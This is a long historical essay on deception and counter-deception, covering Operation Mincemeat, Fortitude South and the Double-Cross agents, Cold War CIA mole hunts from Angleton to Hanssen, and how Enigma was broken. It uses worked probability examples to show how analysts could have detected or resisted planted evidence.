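In January 1943 the Allies decided to invade Sicily next. The choice was so obvious that Churchill supposedly said everyone but a "bloody fool" would know. The British wanted Germany to expect landings in Greece and Sardinia instead, so two officers, Ewen Montagu and Charles Cholmondeley, planned Operation Mincemeat. They obtained the body of Glyndwr Michael, a homeless man who had died after eating rat poison, dressed it as a fictitious Major William Martin of the Royal Marines and chained a briefcase to its coat. Early on 30 April a submarine crew put the body into the sea near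 Huelva in southern Spain.

The Germans first had to infer that Martin had died in a plane crash. This was plausible because a real British courier had washed up in Spain after a crash seven months earlier. At the autopsy, the British vice-consul suggested that the two Spanish doctors stop for lunch because of the heat and the smell, and they certified that Martin had drowned.

The Germans also had to believe that Martin had existed. His pockets contained love letters, a receipt for an engagement ring, a bank's demand that he repay an overdraft and ticket stubs from a London theatre. A careful reader could reconstruct his movements from 18 to 24 April.

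The most important item was a personal letter to General Harold Alexander in North Africa, actually written by Lieutenant General Archibald Nye, the army's second most senior officer in London. Among gossip about medals and appointments, Nye mentioned reinforcing the assaults on two places in Greece and named Sicily as a "cover target". This gave the Germans a reason to dismiss any preparations against Sicily that they noticed, such as air raids on its airfields, as a feint.

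Finally, the Germans had to believe that the British didn't know the letter had been read, or they would have expected the British to change their plan. Spain was officially neutral, but its officials often helped the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service. The British sent anxious telegrams about the briefcase in a code they knew the Germans had broken. After the head of the Abwehr intervened, the Spanish wound the damp letters around a probe and pulled them out of their envelopes without breaking the seals. They photographed the letters, soaked them in salt water and put them back. When the envelopes reached London, examiners found that a planted eyelash was missing and that someone had folded the paper more than once. The British then sent another telegram in the broken code, saying that nobody had opened the letters.

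On 14 May British codebreakers read a German message warning of an invasion in the Balkans. Hitler told Admiral Karl Dönitz that the letters confirmed his view that the main attacks would be against Sardinia and southern Greece, and he sent an armoured division from France to Greece. But he had already been worried about the Balkans, which supplied Germany with copper, chrome and oil, so it is hard to tell how much the letters changed his plans. Mussolini still thought Sicily the most likely target.

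Suppose a German analyst began with a 60% chance that the target was Sicily and a 40% chance that it was Greece. The analyst would need to compare the chance that a genuine letter naming Greece would reach Germany by accident with the chance that the British would plant such a letter if they were going to Sicily. If these are 1 in 50 and 1 in 100, the letter lowers the probability of Sicily to 43%. If accidents are rarer, say 1 in 1,000, the letter is ten times as likely to appear if the target is Sicily than if it is Greece, and the probability of Sicily rises to 94%. The theatre tickets don't help, because a competent forger would include them too.

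Analysts had little evidence about how often such accidents happened. After the earlier crash, the Germans had copied a French agent's notebook and dismissed it as disinformation. The US Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, a manual on battlefield deception, describes a similar mistake early in the war. A German plane carrying officers with plans to attack Belgium and the Netherlands made a forced landing in Belgium, and the Belgians thought the plans were too good to be true. In North Africa, by contrast, the Germans accepted a false British map they had found in an armoured car and followed it over rough ground to a strong British position.

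### The Double-Cross system and Fortitude South

By 1944 the British controlled every German agent in Britain. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, recounts that the Abwehr sent 21 agents ahead of Germany's planned invasion in 1940. Twenty surrendered or were caught, and the other killed himself. The Abwehr had exposed new arrivals by telling them to contact agents already in the country, who were working for MI5. The Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, or "double cross", decided what each double agent could report.

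The most trusted double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He had offered to spy for Germany in England, but went to Lisbon instead and invented his reports with the help of a guidebook. After he reached London in 1942, he and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, created a network of 27 imaginary sub-agents. MI5's *Agent GARBO* explains how true reports made the network credible. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of the imaginary agents reported by letter that a convoy had left Scotland in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landings but arrived too late to be useful. The Germans replied that they were sorry it was late but that his last reports were "magnificent".

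Fortitude South was the plan to persuade Germany that the main invasion of France would come in the Pas de Calais, across the narrowest part of the Channel, rather than in Normandy. The plan centred on the First US Army Group, supposedly waiting in south-east England under General George Patton. MI5 puts its imaginary strength at 11 divisions, or 150,000 men. Radio operators imitated its traffic, and double agents passed on fragments of information about its units. One of these agents was Brutus, a Polish air force officer whom the Germans had recruited after capturing him.

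According to *Behind Enemy Plans* (Podliska, Hecox and Sagun, 2021), the German army's western intelligence branch reported 75 to 90 Allied divisions in April and May 1944. The paper attributes the inflated count to double agents and to rivalry between German offices. The inflated count led Hitler to expect a diversionary attack before the main one.

Garbo prepared to warn the Germans of the invasion at 3 a.m. on 6 June, too late to do the Allies much harm, but the German radio operator wasn't listening. Garbo complained bitterly the next day, and the missed warning improved his reputation. On 9 June he sent a long report arguing that the Normandy landings were a diversion, because Patton's army group had not moved. MI5 writes that Germany kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August. In late July the Germans told Garbo that he had won the Iron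 Cross.

### What Fortitude achieved

The historian Michael Howard, quoted in The Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies*, called Fortitude "perhaps the most complex and successful deception operation" in the history of war. Barbier, in a later history of the operation, argues that other factors contributed at least as much to the Allied victory and that the landings could have succeeded without it. A HistoryNet column summarises two of her reasons. Allied bombing had damaged French railways so badly that the German Fifteenth Army, which held the Pas de Calais, would probably have reached Normandy late whatever its orders. The Germans had also expected a landing in the Pas de Calais from the start, so the deception at best strengthened that belief.

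The damage to the railways would have mattered most in the first days. Calais is roughly 350 kilometres by road from the Normandy battlefield, so infantry marching 20 kilometres a day could have covered the distance in under three weeks, though they would have had to cross the Seine under air attack. An order on 10 June could therefore have brought many of the divisions into a battle that lasted until late August. According to the British official history, which MI5 quotes, their intervention "really might have tipped the balance".

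It's harder to tell how long the divisions would have stayed without the deception. The same problem arose with a related operation meant to threaten an invasion of Norway. The British read German messages, saw that no large force was leaving, and concluded that the operation had worked. The US Army manual calls that conclusion completely wrong, because Hitler regarded Norway as his "zone of destiny" and would have kept the troops there anyway.

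The evidence is better for Fortitude South. After the landings, Field Marshal Erwin Rommel proposed moving divisions from the Pas de Calais to Normandy, but the commander in the west, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, overruled him. A belief in a second landing helped to stop the move. Fortitude probably delayed German reinforcements by weeks, but that doesn't show the Allies would have lost without it.

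### Why good reasoning was part of the trap

The Germans had sound reasons to expect an attack in the Pas de Calais. Another article on HistoryNet lists the short crossing, good fighter cover, the nearby port of Antwerp and the direct route to the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. An analyst who knew nothing about Allied plans could reasonably have judged it the most likely landing site.

It is easier to help an enemy keep a belief than to change it, which deception planners call Magruder's principle. Evidence for a new belief has to overcome the old one, and the target will look for flaws in that evidence. According to the NSA (2018), decrypted messages sometimes gave British planners insight into German preconceptions, and the planners designed false information to fit them.

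The deception also depended on careful analysis by the Germans. Agents reported shoulder badges, troop movements and remarks by indiscreet soldiers, and left the Germans to work out that the units belonged to one army group. An analyst too lazy to fit these reports together might never have come to believe in Patton's imaginary army. People also tend to trust a conclusion more when they have worked for it, and the Abwehr's struggle to get Major Martin's letters from the Spanish may be an example.

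Once the Germans had accepted the false count of divisions, correct arithmetic made the error worse. Someone who believed that the Allies had 80 divisions and saw a dozen in Normandy would logically conclude that most of the army was still in Britain. Hitler guessed in early April that the Allies would attack Normandy, but this didn't protect him from the deception, because he could still expect a second, larger landing elsewhere.

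Tavares calls the system a "closed loop". The British fed the Germans a story, read their enciphered reactions and changed the parts the Germans doubted. A German analyst was therefore trying to detect a deception the British could keep improving.

### The record of 232 engagements

Mincemeat and Fortitude are famous because they worked. For broader evidence, the 1980 CIA study *Deception Maxims* used data that Whaley, the historian of Barbarossa, had collected on 232 military engagements between 1914 and 1973. The attacker used deception in 131 of them and achieved surprise in 123 of those, or 94%. Surprise followed in 106 of the 110 cases (96%) where the deception fitted the target's preconceptions, and in 17 of the 21 (81%) where it didn't.

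This is some support for Magruder's principle, but it depends on four failures in each group. If preconceptions made no difference, the second group would have at least four of the eight failures about 2% of the time. Deceivers in the data usually followed the principle, since 84% of the deceptions fitted what the target already believed.

The study also examined repeated false alerts, which lead a defender to ignore a real warning. In early 1942 the Germans jammed British radar at the same time every day until its operators attributed the interference to atmospheric conditions. On 12 February three German warships escaped from Brest under cover of the jamming. The operators were right that another day of interference was no sign of a breakout, but they should have asked why it came at the same time every day.

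Surprise occurred in 92% of engagements with false alerts and 67% of those without. It occurred in all 23 engagements that combined false alerts with other deception. The US Army manual gives 67% as the success rate for deception without false alerts, but that can't be right. Removing those 23 engagements from the 131 with deception leaves 100 surprises in 108 engagements, or 93%. The 67% must also include the 101 engagements without deception. If so, surprise occurred in only about 40% of them.

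A rise from 40% to 94% would be a very large effect, but the sample probably exaggerates it. Historians are much more likely to write about a deception that worked than about dummy tanks that the enemy never noticed. If deception succeeded half the time, we would expect about 123 failures alongside the 123 successes, but Whaley's data contain only eight. The US Army manual describes some failures, including a fake German invasion of England in 1941 for which the Germans had only 5 landing barges and 10 fishing boats.

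Commanders who used deception probably also took more trouble over concealment and timing, so some of the surprise attributed to deception may be due to those other precautions. Hindsight also makes it easy to conclude, after a successful surprise, that the attacker exploited the defender's preconceptions. The data are decent evidence that attackers who try deception often achieve surprise, but can't show how often a typical attempt works.

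### How analysts can detect deception

The physicist R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence during the war, stressed the value of independent channels. According to what planners call Jones's lemma, deception gets harder as the target gains more channels of information, because the deceiver has to keep the false story consistent across all of them. But a deceiver who controls several channels can make the story more convincing, because the target sees them agree.

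Suppose a German analyst thinks the main attack is equally likely to come at the Pas de Calais or Normandy, and three channels report a large army in Kent. Each genuine channel would have a 50% chance of reporting this if the target was the Pas de Calais, and a 10% chance of reporting it by mistake if it was Normandy. If the British controlled the channels, all three would report the army when the target was Normandy, and none would when it was the Pas de Calais. The table shows how much evidence the reports provide if the analyst suspects that the British might control all three.

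| Chance that the British control all three channels | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the Pas de Calais |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | 99% |
| 1% | 11 | 92% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 53% |

A 10% suspicion makes three apparently excellent reports almost worthless and an independent check much more useful. Suppose a reconnaissance plane had a 90% chance of photographing the army if it existed, and a 10% chance of mistaking dummies for it if it didn't. If the photographs showed empty fields, the analyst who had never doubted the agents would still give the Pas de Calais a 93% probability, while the analyst with a 10% suspicion would drop to 11%.

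Analysts can test an agent by asking for information that they can check and that a controller can't safely invent. The Germans came close to doing this when they asked Garbo to send someone to the Isle of Wight. According to MI5's files, getting an agent onto the island would have been difficult, if not impossible. So Garbo and Harris wrote an adventure story about a secret journey there, and the Germans were impressed. They should have considered how an amateur had managed it. Asking questions also carries a risk. The British learned from the Abwehr's questionnaires what Germany didn't know and what it might be planning.

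Small incongruities can also help expose deception. While in Lisbon and claiming to be in Britain, Garbo reported that men in Glasgow would do anything "for a litre of wine". He also invented a large convoy to Malta, which U-boat commanders prepared to intercept. None of this proved that he was a fraud, because real agents make mistakes and convoys change course, but an analyst who kept a list of such oddities would have had growing reason for doubt.

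The Germans missed a better opportunity to examine Major Martin's body. Colvin notes in *The corpse who helped sink Hitler* that a German pathologist in Madrid specialised in drownings and would have recognised that the man had been dead for three months, but he didn't travel to see the body.

Few of the people handling the evidence had much reason to check it. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes a passage describing Abwehr officers who lived comfortably in neutral cities and felt they earned their keep by supplying any information at all. Karl-Erich Kühlenthal, who took the Mincemeat documents to Germany, had a Jewish grandmother, depended on the protection of the Abwehr's chief, and badly needed a success. Baron Alexis von Roenne, who led the army's western intelligence branch, was an anti-Nazi conspirator. Colvin suggests he may have distrusted the documents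 but let them pass to hasten Hitler's fall.

It is unclear whether any government can reliably see through deception. In *On Countering Strategic Deception*, Harris (1973) found that the public record didn't confirm that anyone could, though he allowed that the record was murky.

### Whether German evidence was enough

A better German analyst could have resisted Mincemeat. Sicily was the natural target, and the letter could have been a plant. The analyst might also have noticed which places the Allies didn't seem to threaten. British planners had worried about this, and dropped several pretended attacks because Sicily was becoming almost the only objective without one. The analyst could reasonably have put the chance of an attack on Sicily at 50% or more and sent the pathologist to Huelva. Those odds would have justified reinforcing the island, even without proof of a hoax.

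Fortitude was a harder problem. Before 6 June, an analyst who suspected the agents could have judged Normandy and the Pas de Calais about equally likely targets, but couldn't have learned which was the real one from reports the British controlled. The Germans needed an independent source, such as regular photographs of English ports or a genuine spy. With better reasoning, they could have realized how badly they needed one. Podliska and colleagues report that radio intercepts indicated on 5 June that the invasion would come the next day, but Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, thought it would be a feint.

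After the Normandy landings, each day without a second landing should have been some evidence that none was planned, as the missing ultimatum was evidence before Barbarossa. If an analyst on 9 June thought a second landing was 80% likely to be planned, and that a planned landing had a 5% chance of coming on any given day, the probability would fall to 46% by 9 July and 16% by 8 August if none came. However, the British story partly explained the delay. It presented Normandy as a way to draw German troops away from the Pas de Calais, so the Allies would wait for those troops to leave before landing there. While the troops stayed, the Germans had little reason to be surprised that no second landing came.

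An analyst who saw through the story would also have had to persuade Hitler and Rundstedt without alerting the British. If the analyst had reported these doubts in a message that British codebreakers could read, the Twenty Committee might have learned of them in time for Garbo to answer them.

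## Cold War mole hunts and the problem of suspecting every source

From 1954 to 1974, James Angleton ran counterintelligence at the CIA, the work of protecting the agency from enemy spies. He had served in London during the Second World War and knew how completely the British had controlled Germany's agents through the Double-Cross system. He came to believe that the KGB, the Soviet security service, was doing the same to the CIA. Royden (2011) tells the story in *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, drawing largely on the agency's own classified studies.

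Angleton's fear had some basis. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police controlled the Trust, a supposed opposition movement that several Western services secretly supported. Polish intelligence did the same from 1948 to 1952 with a resistance group backed by the United States and Britain. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who had met Angleton at least 22 times while posted to Washington, turned out to be a mole, a Soviet spy inside his own service. He fled to Moscow in 1963.

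### Golitsyn and Nosenko

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level KGB officer, defected in Helsinki on 15 December 1961. At first he said he knew of only one spy in the CIA, called Sasha, who had worked in Germany and whose surname he thought began with K and ended in "ski". He ruled out the idea that the KGB had anyone in the agency at the level of a country desk. Over the next two years he came to claim that the Soviet Union had staged its split with China, that the KGB had several moles in the CIA, and that it would send false defectors to protect them and discredit him.

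Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, had approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962. He wanted about $250 to replace missing money, and in return he helped identify William Vassall, a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty. In January 1964 he returned to Geneva and defected. He said he had been responsible for the KGB's handling of Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union before shooting President Kennedy, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald.

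Angleton and Golitsyn argued that Nosenko was a plant. They were convinced that a mole had betrayed Petr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer caught spying for the CIA. They reasoned that the same mole would have reported Nosenko's approach in 1962, so the KGB would not have let Nosenko travel again unless it controlled him.

This argument is only as strong as the belief in the mole. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 30% chance that a mole had reported the 1962 meeting. A genuine Nosenko couldn't have returned to Geneva if a mole had reported it, but otherwise he could have travelled as easily as a plant. His return then multiplies the odds that he was genuine by 0.7, which lowers an even chance to about 41%. Only an analyst who was certain of the mole could be certain that Nosenko was a plant, and the KGB might have caught Popov through surveillance or a handler's mistake rather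 than through a mole.

### The confinement and the damaged careers

In April 1964 the CIA gave Nosenko a lie-detector test. Someone had told the examiner that Nosenko was a plant and that the test was meant to break his story. The agency then held him for more than three years, much of it in near-total isolation, while interrogators tried to make him confess. Golitsyn advised them behind the scenes. Richard Helms, who then ran the CIA's operations, later said he had approved the isolation because it was so important to check what Nosenko said about Oswald.

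With Angleton's support, Golitsyn read CIA personnel files to look for moles. In October 1964 he named five suspects and said there could be 30 moles. The FBI joined the hunt in November and left three months later. Only one mole, Sasha, turned out to be real. He was Igor Orlov, who had worked for the CIA in Munich under the name Kopatskiy but had since left the agency.

Before Golitsyn's further information led to Orlov, he had picked the name Klibanski from a list of employees with Slavic names. Klibanski was the birth name of Peter Karlow, a CIA officer. The FBI concluded in 1963 that Karlow wasn't Sasha, but the CIA pressed him to resign anyway. Golitsyn also accused Richard Kovich, another officer, whose career stalled although the FBI found no basis for investigating him. Congress later passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's family.

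David Murphy, who ran the CIA's Soviet operations and later wrote the book about Stalin's warnings, had accepted Angleton's theory. Golitsyn named him as a suspect too, apparently partly because Murphy had refused him some files. Angleton's own staff cleared Murphy in 1970, but Angleton went on distrusting him. This was apparently the final reason a new director, William Colby, forced Angleton to retire in December 1974.

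### The reviews and the remaining dissent

Leonard McCoy, a CIA reports officer, argued in a 31-page paper in December 1965 that Nosenko was genuine and that his leads were much better than Golitsyn's vague ones. Murphy rejected the paper, so in 1967 McCoy wrote directly to Helms, by then the director. That October the agency's Office of Security took over the case and ended Nosenko's solitary confinement. Its new lie-detector tests indicated that he was substantially truthful. In September 1968 the FBI reported that it had no good reason to doubt him, and in October the security officer Bruce Solie concluded that the KGB had not sent him. Solie credited Nosenko with information on some 2,000 KGB officers and 300 KGB agents or contacts.

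The CIA's *The Monster Plot* (1976), a longer review by the former operations officer John Hart, also defended Nosenko. Hart criticised what he called "mirror reading", which led officers to doubt information from a supposedly tainted source even when they could confirm it. But MuckRock's *James Angleton and the author of report that "debunked" his work agreed* points out that Hart made his case partly by denouncing Angleton and his staff, so his review isn't neutral either.

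Tennent Bagley, who had met Nosenko in Geneva and led his interrogation, maintained until his death in 2014 that Nosenko was a plant. Nosenko had lied about his rank, and he admitted inventing a telegram recalling him to Moscow, his stated reason for defecting at once. Bagley also argued that Nosenko's best leads concerned operations that Golitsyn had already endangered, including Vassall's. Peter Deriabin, an earlier KGB defector who questioned Nosenko, was also certain that the KGB had sent him.

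The official verdict is still more likely to be right. An officer in trouble who wanted asylum might well exaggerate his rank and the danger he was in, and such clumsy lies would be at least as odd coming from a plant whose story professionals had prepared. Bagley's point about the leads is harder to answer, because a controller loses little by giving up a spy who is about to be caught.

### Why no report could settle the matter

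Angleton's theory could explain anything Nosenko said. It held that the KGB used true reports to build trust and false ones to deceive the CIA. When two theories predict true and false reports about equally often, every likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the reports give little reason to prefer either theory.

Suppose a plant gives true information 90% of the time to build trust, while an honest defector, who sometimes misremembers, is right 95% of the time. Each report that an analyst finds to be true multiplies the odds that the source is honest by 95/90, or about 1.06. Ten independent true reports multiply the odds by only about 1.7. An analyst who began at even odds would then be 63% confident that the source was honest, and one who began 80% sure that he was a plant would still be 70% sure.

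The first analyst would need 55 true reports in a row to reach 95% confidence, and even an honest defector would produce such a run only about 6% of the time. If the controller raised the plant's accuracy to 95%, no number of reports would help. The same difficulty arises in Axelrod's timing model, because a double agent saved for one decisive lie tells the truth until then.

The example doesn't justify growing suspicion either. A false report doubles the odds that the defector is a plant, so a true report must lower them slightly. Angleton was suspicious of Nosenko's errors, but he also found it incredible that anyone would hand over such valuable information for a few hundred dollars. Good and bad information can't both be evidence of a plant, just as finding weapons and finding none couldn't both have been evidence that Iraq was armed.

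More sources didn't help, because under Angleton's theory any Soviet volunteer who vouched for Nosenko was another plant. A second source adds evidence only if the analyst would believe him whether he confirmed or contradicted the first. Angleton dismissed Dimitriy Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who became one of the CIA's most productive sources. He even came to doubt Oleg Penkovskiy, who had supplied important intelligence during the Cuban missile crisis and whom the Soviets executed in 1963.

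### What stops the regress

Suspicion of this kind can go on forever. The CIA expects a plant to tell the truth about small matters, so the KGB lets him reveal something bigger. The CIA anticipates that and treats big revelations as bait, so the KGB can send a plant who looks too obvious to be one. At each step the analyst reverses his reading of the same report without learning anything new. To end the cycle, he needs evidence that a controller could not arrange, or would lose too much by arranging.

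Nosenko's description of hidden microphones in the American embassy in Moscow may be evidence that he was a genuine defector. Golitsyn had given a vague lead to them, but the Americans found the system only after Nosenko described it in detail. Suppose a genuine defector in his position would have revealed it 90% of the time, and the KGB would have let a plant do so 5% of the time. The disclosure would then be 18 times as likely from a genuine defector, which would raise an even chance that he was genuine to 95%. If the KGB thought that Golitsyn had already revealed the microphones, it might have allowed the disclosure 30% of the time. The ratio would then be only 3, and the probability 75%. Marwan's warning in 1973 was stronger evidence of this kind because it revealed the date of the attack.

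Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior KGB officer who defected in August 1985, exposed two Americans who had spied for the Soviets, Ronald Pelton and Edward Lee Howard. He also said Nosenko was genuine. But he returned to the Soviet Union three months later, and some suspected that he too had been a plant. Pelton and Howard had both left their agencies by then, so the KGB might have sacrificed them to protect a better spy. But it would have had to risk a senior officer who could tell the Americans much more.

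The KGB did sometimes send false volunteers. Orleans, in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2025), reconstructs the case of Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB officer who approached the CIA's Moscow chief on a night train in May 1987. Over the previous two years the CIA had lost many of its Soviet agents because one of its officers, Aldrich Ames, had sold their names. Zhomov was sent to persuade the CIA that skilful surveillance had caught the agents.

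Zhomov warned that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers, and over the following months they appeared. He also supplied a complete and accurate list of the arrested agents. The KGB lost very little by revealing this true information, because it controlled the false volunteers and had already caught the agents.

Zhomov, a KGB staff officer, also broke a rule that CIA officers had come to rely on, that the KGB did not use staff officers as bait. In 1971 the CIA officer Burton Gerber had reviewed sources whom Angleton condemned and found that most were probably genuine. The KGB had not used a staff officer as bait in any of the cases he studied, since one who really defected could do enormous damage. Orleans thinks Ames had probably told the KGB about the rule, and a test based on an opponent's past habits stops being reliable once the opponent learns of it.

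In November 1989 another KGB officer, Sergey Papushin, defected and recognised Zhomov's photograph. Papushin said that Zhomov was happily married, although Zhomov had told the CIA that his failing marriage was one reason he wanted to leave. This was useful because the KGB hadn't planned for the CIA being able to ask Papushin. But the five people at headquarters who knew about the case still couldn't agree on whether Zhomov was genuine. A majority thought he was in only about half of their straw polls.

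The CIA finally offered to get him out. It gave him an altered American passport and planned his escape through Estonia to Helsinki in July 1990. He never arrived, and sent an angry note saying the passport was too risky to use. A genuine spy might also have lost his nerve, but the KGB could hardly have let a plant who knew so much go through with the escape, so the CIA learned more from the offer than it would have from another year of his reports.

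### How the CIA found Ames

Ames worked in counterintelligence in the CIA's Soviet division. He began spying in April 1985, and in June he gave the KGB the names of more than a dozen agents. The FBI did not arrest him until February 1994. Paul Redmond, a later chief of counterintelligence, believed that the reaction against Angleton had gone so far that spies in the agency went undetected. The CIA had moved from suspecting nearly everyone to suspecting too few people, without getting much better at identifying the real spies.

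The losses of 1985 and 1986 showed that something was badly wrong, but not who was responsible. bin Oslan and Johnson (2024), in *Spies in a Barrel*, make a similar distinction in a formal model of counterintelligence, which the *Journal of Theoretical Politics* published in December 2025. They assume that both governments can see how much damage a mole does, even if nobody knows the mole's name. When a government detects foreign spying, it can expose it and disrupt relations, or ignore it for the sake of trade and other benefits. It should ignore spying up to the level

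x = α(1 − δ) ÷ [δ(1 − α)],

where α is the benefit of keeping good relations for one period and δ is how much the government values the next period compared with this one. If α is 0.5 and δ is 0.6, the limit is about 0.67, on a scale where 1 is all-out spying. A mole who costs the government 0.1 per period reduces the benefit to 0.4 and the limit to 0.44. So known treachery makes a government less willing to tolerate its rival's other spies. The model also suggests that a service whose operations nobody disturbs shouldn't assume that they are undetected, or that the enemy controls them. But it leaves out deception and the search for the mole, so it can't help an analyst decide whom to suspect.

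The CIA found Ames mainly by combining records. In 1989 a colleague, Diana Worthen, reported that he was living far beyond his salary. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. A small team later listed the employees who had known about the lost cases, and in 1992 one of its members, Sandy Grimes, compared Ames's bank deposits with his reported meetings with a Soviet diplomat. He had lunch with the diplomat on 17 May 1985 and deposited $9,000 the next day. Deposits also matched two more lunches that July.

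An innocent officer would very rarely have such a pattern in his bank account, so it was strong evidence that Ames was a spy. The lie-detector tests he had passed in 1986 and 1991 were much weaker evidence that he was not. The FBI then watched him, searched his rubbish and found a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá. The team had not seen the bank records before, but good analysis could have led someone to request them in 1989. A better analyst might therefore have shortened the hunt by several years, though by 1989 the KGB had already arrested most of the agents Ames had betrayed.

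### Hanssen and the wrong suspect

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who specialised in counterintelligence, sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. After Ames was arrested, investigators realised that he couldn't have caused all the losses. For example, someone had warned the KGB in 1989 that the FBI was investigating an American diplomat, Felix Bloch. The investigators looked for the culprit in the CIA and settled on Brian Kelley, an officer who had worked on the Bloch case.

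Kelley was innocent. When FBI agents secretly searched his home, they found a map of a local park on which he had recorded his jogging times, and took it for a plan of secret exchanges with the Russians. They sent a man to his door, posing as a messenger from Moscow, to warn him that he was in danger and should flee. Kelley reported the visit the next day, and he also passed a lie-detector test. Investigators took his behaviour as a sign of how skilled a spy he was, and the CIA put him on leave in 1999. Like Angleton, the investigators had a theory that could explain both guilty and innocent behaviour.

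The investigators then got evidence that didn't depend on their theory. In 2000 the FBI paid a former Russian intelligence officer, reportedly $7 million, for material from the KGB's file on the mole. It included a recording of a 1986 telephone call. The investigators expected to hear Kelley, but the voice was Hanssen's. Hanssen's fingerprints were also on a plastic bag in the file that the mole had used to wrap documents.

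NOIR4USA's *Rationales for the NOIR Concept* argues that defections from the other side expose almost all spies, and that spy hunters seldom find them in time. The group is promoting a different approach to insider spies, so it has a reason to stress spy hunters' failures, but Hanssen's case fits its argument. A better analyst would have been less sure that Kelley was the spy and would have looked inside the FBI earlier. Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, said he had warned a supervisor in 1990 about unexplained cash in Hanssen's house. The warning might have been enough to start an investigation, but Hanssen would have been one suspect among several until the FBI obtained the tape and the fingerprints.

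## Codebreaking at Bletchley Park and after: how concealment was broken

Codebreakers can check their conclusions much more easily than spy hunters can, because only the right key turns an intercepted message into readable text. During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, read a great deal of Germany's secret radio traffic. The German armed forces encrypted most of it with a cipher machine called Enigma.

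### How Enigma worked

Enigma looked like a typewriter with a lamp for each letter. When the operator pressed a key, current passed through a plugboard, where ten cables swapped ten pairs of letters and left the other six unchanged. It then crossed three rotors, wheels whose internal wiring scrambled the alphabet. A reflector sent it back through the rotors by a different path and through the plugboard again, and a lamp lit to show the enciphered letter. The right-hand rotor advanced with every key pressed, so typing E twice usually lit two different lamps.

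The reflector joined the letters in pairs. If A became Q at some position in a message, Q would have become A at that position, so a receiver with the same settings could decipher the message by typing in the ciphertext. But the current could not return along the wire it had arrived on, so no letter could become itself.

The army's operators used three rotors out of five. Ostwald and Weierud (2017), in *Modern Breaking of Enigma Ciphertexts*, count about 26 million rotor settings that mattered for a typical message and 150 trillion ways to plug in ten cables, for a total of roughly 4 × 10²¹ combinations. A machine that tested a billion a second would need more than 120,000 years to try them all. But messages on the same network usually shared most of their settings for a day, so solving one made the rest easy to read.

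### The Polish break

Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at Poland's Cipher Bureau, worked out the wiring of the German army's Enigma rotors in December 1932 without ever seeing one. A French spy in Berlin, Hans-Thilo Schmidt, had supplied manuals and some of the daily settings. The French made no progress with them and shared them with Britain and Poland, but only the Poles solved the machine. Rejewski wrote equations for the unknown wiring, and when they gave inconsistent results he guessed that the keyboard was connected to the rotors in alphabetical order. The British codebreaker Dilly Knox was astonished to learn later that the answer was so simple. The Poles may have had more intercepted messages, but this is still good evidence that one analyst can learn far more than others from the same stolen papers.

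Rejewski also exploited a German procedure. Operators chose a three-letter key for each message and enciphered the key twice at the start, so that IHLIHL might become DQYQQT. The first and fourth letters, D and Q, therefore stood for the same letter. With enough messages from one day, Rejewski could link such pairs into loops. The plugboard changed the letters in the loops but not the loops' lengths, so he could ignore the plugboard while looking for the rotor setting. The Poles spent over a year cataloguing the loop lengths for all 105,456 rotor settings, after which they could find a day's settings in about 15 minutes.

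In December 1938 the Germans increased the number of available rotors from three to five, which raised the possible rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles soon worked out the new wiring but couldn't afford ten times as much equipment. In July 1939, five weeks before the war, they gave their methods to Britain and France. The Bletchley veteran Peter Calvocoressi wrote that the best-qualified judges thought the Polish help had saved perhaps a year.

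### Guessing a phrase

The British needed a method that would still work if the Germans stopped repeating the key, which they did in May 1940. The method they developed started with a "crib", a phrase that the codebreakers expected a message to contain. One German outpost in North Africa regularly reported *Keine besonderen Ereignisse*, meaning "nothing to report". A codebreaker could slide those 25 letters along the ciphertext and reject any position where a letter matched the ciphertext letter above it. In a wrong position each letter has about a 1 in 26 chance of matching, so this test rejects roughly 62% of wrong positions.

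The bombe, an electromechanical machine designed by the mathematician Alan Turing, then tested rotor settings for contradictions. For example, with the crib in the position under test, its E might line up with A in the ciphertext at one place, its A with N at another, and its N with E at a third. The test starts from an assumed rotor setting and the assumption that the plugboard swaps E with K.

1. At the first place, the rotors turn K into T, so the plugboard must swap A with T.
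2. At the second, they turn T into R, so it must swap N with R.
3. At the third, they turn R into B, so it must swap E with B.

But E can't be swapped with both K and B, so one of the assumptions is wrong. If every possible partner for E leads to a contradiction, the rotor setting is wrong and the bombe moves on to the next.

With a single loop like this, about one of the 26 possible partners for E would survive by chance at each wrong setting, so the codebreakers preferred cribs with several loops. Turing calculated that a crib of eight letters could be enough if it had three loops, while one with no loops needed at least 16.

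The bombe had to test only about a million combinations of rotor order and starting position, because contradictions ruled out wrong plugboard settings without a separate test of each of the 150 trillion possibilities. Better reasoning greatly reduced the search, but it depended on guessing part of the message correctly.

### What the mistakes gave away

Without German mistakes, the Allies almost certainly couldn't have broken the plugboard Enigma with the methods they had. Operators made some of these mistakes themselves, and others were in the rules they followed.

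| German practice | What it gave away |
|---|---|
| Enciphering the message key twice, until May 1940 | Pairs of ciphertext letters that stood for the same letter |
| Choosing keys such as AAA, or neighbouring letters on the keyboard | A short list of keys to try first |
| Using stock phrases | Cribs for the bombe |
| Starting with the rotors close to where they stood after the daily set-up | The approximate ring settings, which were part of the day's key |
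| Sending the same text in a weaker cipher | A long and reliable crib |
| Never using a rotor in the same place two days running | Nearly half of the 60 rotor orders, which codebreakers could skip |

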